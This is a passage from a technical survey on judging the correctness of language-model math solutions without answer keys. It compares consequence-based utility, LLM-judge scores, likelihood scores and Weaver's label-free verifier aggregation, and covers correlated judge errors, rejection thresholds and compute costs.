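*Judging What We Cannot Solve* introduced a method in February 2026 that doesn't evaluate the text directly. Consequence-Based Utility measures whether a solution helps a model solve related problems with known answers. The model reads the original problem and the candidate solution C, then makes T attempts at each of m related problems. The score is the share of attempts that succeed:

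U(C) = (1/mT) Σⱼ Σₜ vⱼₜ

Here vⱼₜ is 1 if attempt t at problem j reaches the known answer and 0 otherwise. If the model succeeds on 20 of 32 attempts at one related problem and 12 of 32 at another, the utility is 0.5.

A problem related to the abc problem might be to maximise a²b when positive a and b add up to 12. The standard proof carries over because a/2, a/2 and b also add up to 12, so their product, a²b/4, is at most 64, and a²b is at most 256. A model that imitated the invalid symmetry argument might set a = b = 6 and answer 216, so that argument would get a lower utility.

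The researchers tested the method on 192 research-level problems (70 originals and 122 variants) by mathematics faculty. Each original had nine solutions by models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, four of them correct. Human reviewers checked both the derivations and the answers. Four open models then scored the solutions in two ways, by utility and by rating them from 1 to 10 as judges, with 64 runs per solution for each method.

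| Scoring model | AUROC as judge | AUROC of utility | Top-ranked solution correct, judge | Top-ranked solution correct, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.690 | 0.792 | 72.1% | 74.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.714 | 0.796 | 67.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.658 | 0.762 | 61.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.695 | 0.714 | 62.6% | 73.4% |

These AUROCs compare solutions to the same problem, so a method can't do well just by recognising hard problems. The GPT-OSS-20B result is especially relevant because that model is much weaker than some of the solvers it checked. The judges were prompted to solve each problem first, which Sun and colleagues associate with missed flaws. That instruction probably doesn't explain the difference, since two other prompts produced nearly the same rankings with the GPT-OSS models.

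The advantage was greatest on problems that the scoring model usually couldn't solve. The researchers also examined 112 wrong solutions to which GPT-OSS-120B gave above-average scores as a judge but below-average utility scores. Eighty of them skipped necessary steps, which would leave little for another model to reuse. The researchers selected only cases where utility was right and the judge was wrong, so the sample doesn't show how often utility is wrong.

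Correct solutions often have low utility. With Qwen3-235B-A22B as the scoring model, only 52% of the correct model-written solutions had above-average utility for their problem, whereas 90% scored above average when the same model acted as a judge. But across the four scoring models, 8% to 14% of wrong solutions had above-average utility. High utility is therefore stronger evidence that a solution is correct than low utility is that it is wrong.

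The main obstacle is finding related problems with known answers. The researchers paid about $600 for each set, which contained a main problem, up to two variants and their solutions. They also tried generating related problems automatically, keeping only those for which Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and Grok 4 gave the same answer. With GPT-OSS-20B, utility had AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.70 on two such sets, while the judge was near chance. But this method requires three stronger models, which could all make the same mistake, and a language model also supplied the labels.

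The difficulty of the related problems also matters, because the model will solve problems that are too easy and fail ones that are too hard, whichever solution it has read. On a set of easier contest problems, the judge did better than utility, with an AUROC of 0.69 against 0.64.

Utility checks only the final answers to the related problems, so it can still reward invalid reasoning. For example, if the related problem were to maximise the product of four positive numbers that add up to 12, the symmetry argument would get a high score because its answer, 81, is correct. The related problems should therefore include some on which a tempting shortcut gives the wrong answer.

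## Comparing, combining and acting on the scores

Most of the scores come from separate studies with different solvers and problems, so their AUROCs are hard to compare. A few studies computed several scores on the same solutions, and judge scores often did best. But a score good enough for choosing between solutions can still be too unreliable for rejecting them.

### Several scores on the same solutions

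Cheng and colleagues made the fullest comparison in mathematics. They sampled 100 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems from Qwen3-1.7B, using both the base model and the chat version, which was further trained to follow instructions. Each version scored its own solutions by perplexity, summed log-likelihood, the gain in log-likelihood from a passage of preliminary reasoning, and a judge score.

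Among solutions to the same problem, the judge score had the best AUROC for both versions. It was also the best score for picking a single solution on hard problems, where at most half of the solutions were right. Summed log-likelihood was competitive for the chat model but poor for the base model. Part of the judge score's lead may have come from checking the format, because the model was prompted to reject any solution without a properly boxed answer, and the grader looked for the same box.

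Adding a countdown from 50 to 1 just before the verdict improved the base model's top choices by up to about nine percentage points. The judge reads the countdown without writing anything. The AUROC didn't change significantly, so the benefit was confined to the top of the ranking.

Judge scores are not always better than the confidence that models write down. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared the two on 99 factual questions. The judge score had an AUROC of 0.92 for DeepSeek and 0.96 for Claude Sonnet, while written confidence had 0.96 and 0.94. DeepSeek got only about nine questions wrong, so these differences could easily be due to chance. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found a clearer failure on questions about tables. Asking three models whether their own answers were correct gave AUROCs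 of only 0.51 to 0.61, while Gemini's written confidence reached 0.81.

*Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) compared three scores based on token probabilities for picking solutions to MATH-500 problems. Scoring with a smaller model lowered accuracy in eight of nine comparisons, but never by more than five points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning never lowered accuracy by more than seven points, and for one solver it slightly raised accuracy under two of the scores. A weak model may score solutions nearly as well because these scores depend so little on the scoring model following the argument.

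### Choosing a solution and flagging a bad one

Ranking solutions to one problem is a different task from finding bad solutions across many problems. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example. A solver writes ten solutions to each of two problems, getting nine right on the first and one right on the second. Suppose a score gives 1 to every solution to the first problem and 0 to every solution to the second. Its AUROC over all 20 solutions is 0.9, but within each problem it is 0.5, so the score is useless for choosing between solutions to the same problem.

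Real scores show a similar pattern. Zhou and colleagues tested five reasoning models on competition mathematics and GPQA-Diamond. They scored each solution by how far the solver's most probable token was ahead of the twentieth. This score ranked a right solution above a wrong one 80% of the time when the two came from different problems, but only 58% of the time when they came from the same problem. The pooled AUROC was 0.80 because 99% of such pairs came from different problems, so it greatly overstates how well the score chooses between solutions to the same problem.

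Flagging bad solutions with a single threshold also requires a score to mean the same thing on every problem. Cheng and colleagues checked this by pooling all solutions and computing the rank correlation between each score and correctness. Hard problems in the table are those with fewer than half of their solutions correct.

| Score | Base, all problems | Base, hard problems | Chat, all problems | Chat, hard problems |
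|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge score | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Summed log-likelihood | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Per-token log-likelihood | 0.25 | 0.12 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Gain from preliminary reasoning | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.32 | −0.02 |

The judge score was the most reliable on hard problems. For the chat model, solutions with a higher per-token log-likelihood were more likely to be *wrong*, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to fluent, confident mistakes. Even the judge score owed much of its predictive power to differences in difficulty between problems. Its average correlation within a problem was 0.36 for the base model and only 0.21 for the chat model.

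### Estimating reliability from agreement

If no single score is reliable, combining several might help, but some deserve more weight than others. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents Weaver, a method that estimates each verifier's reliability from how often the verifiers agree.

Suppose three verifiers are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, whether or not the solution is correct, and make their mistakes independently. Two verifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the first two agree on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of solutions. The first and third agree on 56%, and the second and third on 54%. Let b be twice a verifier's accuracy minus one. For any two verifiers,

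2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = b₁b₂

The three agreement rates therefore give b₁b₂ = 0.24, b₁b₃ = 0.12 and b₂b₃ = 0.08. So b₁² = 0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36, and b₁ is either 0.6 or −0.6. To choose 0.6, we have to assume that most verifiers beat chance. The first verifier's accuracy is then 80%. This calculation uses no labels.

Weaver fits all the pairs at once, estimating each verifier's accuracy separately for correct and wrong solutions, and then combines the votes using Bayes' rule. If the first verifier accepts a solution, the other two reject it, and half of all solutions are correct, the odds that the solution is correct are (0.8/0.2) × (0.3/0.7) × (0.4/0.6) = 1.14. This is a 53% chance, so the best verifier narrowly outweighs the other two.

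In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 solutions to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. Weaver combined 33 verifiers, a mix of reward models and chat models acting as judges. The solution it selected had the right answer 87.7% of the time on average, compared with 72.2% for a majority vote and 68.4% for a single solution. At least one of the 100 solutions had the right answer on 91.9% of questions. With an 8-billion-parameter solver and verifiers no larger, Weaver reached 70.0% and the majority vote 57.2%.

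Weaver still uses labels for about 1% of the data, or five to ten questions, to estimate the share of correct solutions and to set the cut-offs that turn continuous scores into votes. In one test, a fixed cut-off of 0.5 gave an average of 79.0%. Setting the cut-off with 1% of the labels raised this to 84.5%, and 5% raised it to 87.5%, but using more didn't help. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also used training questions with known answers to exclude reward models that ranked solutions no better than chance.

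The verifiers were also not all weak in the sense used here, since the judges included QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that is probably better at mathematics than the solver. On MATH-500, the best single reward model, chosen using the answer key, scored 94.4%, slightly above Weaver's 93.4%. Weaver's advantage is that nobody has to know in advance which verifier is best.

### When verifiers share a bias

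The calculation gives wrong accuracies if verifiers make the same mistakes. Suppose the second and third verifiers above are both biased towards long solutions, so they agree 70% of the time instead of 54%, while everything else stays the same. The method would then estimate the three accuracies as 63%, 95% and 72%, when they are really 80%, 70% and 60%, and would give the best verifier the least weight. Weaver discards verifiers that accept or reject nearly everything, but this filter wouldn't remove verifiers that share a bias towards length.

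Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence a real panel has. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. When they were unanimous they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Weighting judges by their estimated reliability closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent votes would achieve. Some of the shared "errors" may be sentences on which people reasonably disagree, so checking mathematics could turn out differently.

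Weaver's verifiers seem to have had a similar ceiling. *Weaver*, a post by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, reports that their collective verdict on GPQA-Diamond was right 91% of the time when at least 20 verifiers agreed and 48% of the time when they were evenly split.

Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among repeated votes from the same Qwen3 judge on one benchmark. By Kohli's formula, nine such votes are worth barely more than one.

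Newer methods model the dependence between judges directly. *CARE* (2026) includes hidden factors that affect every judge, such as a preference for wordy text, and *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) estimates the dependence without labels. Both still need some assumption to separate bias from correctness, because verifiers can agree by tracking length instead of correctness, as ICM's labels can.

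### Why a fair AUROC may not justify rejection

Suppose a detector catches 70% of fabricated solutions and wrongly flags 30% of sound ones. If its scores are normally distributed, its AUROC is about 0.77, which is better than many of the results for weak models. The share of its flags that are correct depends on how common fabrication is.

| Fabricated solutions out of 1,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
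|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 294 | 5% |
| 100 | 70 | 270 | 21% |
| 500 | 350 | 150 | 70% |

If 10% of solutions are fabricated, automatic rejection would discard almost four sound solutions for each fabricated one. A stricter threshold helps only a little. If the same detector flagged just 5% of the sound solutions, it would catch about 28% of the fabricated ones, and 38% of its flags would be right. For 90% of flags to be right, the catch rate would have to be 81 times the false alarm rate.

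The same detector could still be very useful for deciding which solutions to read first. An expert who read the 340 flagged solutions would find 70 of the 100 fabricated ones, compared with about 34 from reading 340 solutions at random. The 660 unflagged solutions would include the other 30 fabricated ones, or 4.5%.

### Setting a threshold

Without labels, no single cut-off is safe in every setting. In the factual-question study, DeepSeek's judge score put the average probability that its answers were right at 0.78, but 91% of them were right. A rule that took those probabilities literally would reject too many answers, even though the score ranked them well.

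The simplest approach is to set the threshold by the time available for review, for example by reading the 5% of solutions with the lowest scores. This requires no labels but doesn't show how many errors remain. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) instead trains a confidence estimate on whether a model's separate answers agree, but a wrong answer that the model keeps repeating would count as reliable.

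A small labelled sample helps a great deal if it is random, includes unflagged solutions and is large enough. If an expert reads 50 accepted solutions and finds no fabrication, the true share could still be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 1%, the expert would have to read about 300 and still find none. Catch rates are harder to estimate, because 100 random solutions might include only ten fabricated ones. If the detector catches seven of those ten, its catch rate could be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

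With so few labels, it seems better to use them to check thresholds than to train a new combination of scores. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted verifier weights directly to 1% of the labels, accuracy was about 20% lower on average than with all the labels. Kohli also cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting for the judge's bias can at most halve the number of labels needed.

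An expert should also read some high-scoring solutions. Solutions with shared errors can rank near the top, so an expert who reads only the lowest-scoring ones might never see those errors.

### What the scores cost

The table counts calls to the checking models for one problem. The third row uses two of the solutions as the fixed targets described earlier.

| Method | 8 solutions | 32 solutions |
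|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 8 | 32 |
| Judge score with three wordings | 24 | 96 |
| Solution PMI with two fixed targets | 14 | 62 |
| Solution PMI between all pairs | 64 | 1,024 |
| 33 verifiers, as in Weaver | 264 | 1,056 |

Calls that compare two solutions are also longer. If a problem has 100 tokens and each solution has 1,000, computing eight log-likelihoods means processing 8,800 tokens, while the all-pairs method processes 126,400. Storing the model's internal state after it reads each first solution and reusing it for every second solution reduces the all-pairs total to 64,800. If only one solution exists at first, the solver also has to write the others, which could easily take more compute than the scoring.

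Weaver's full set of verifiers used 35.35 exaFLOPs (35.35 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) to check 100 solutions to a GPQA-Diamond question. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate the combined score, which cut this to 1.01 exaFLOPs, a reduction of 97% rather than the 99.97% they report. The small model kept most of the accuracy after training on 80% of the questions. After training on 5%, its selections were right 42.6% of the time, no better than taking the first solution. The full set of verifiers therefore has to score solutions to many similar questions before the small model can replace it.

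Another way to reduce compute is to concentrate it on difficult problems. Zhou and colleagues used the solver's certainty over its first 1,000 tokens to decide how many solutions to sample for each problem. Compared with always sampling 256, this cut generated tokens by 82% and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. A similar rule could limit all-pairs PMI to problems where a score that takes less compute leaves substantial doubt.
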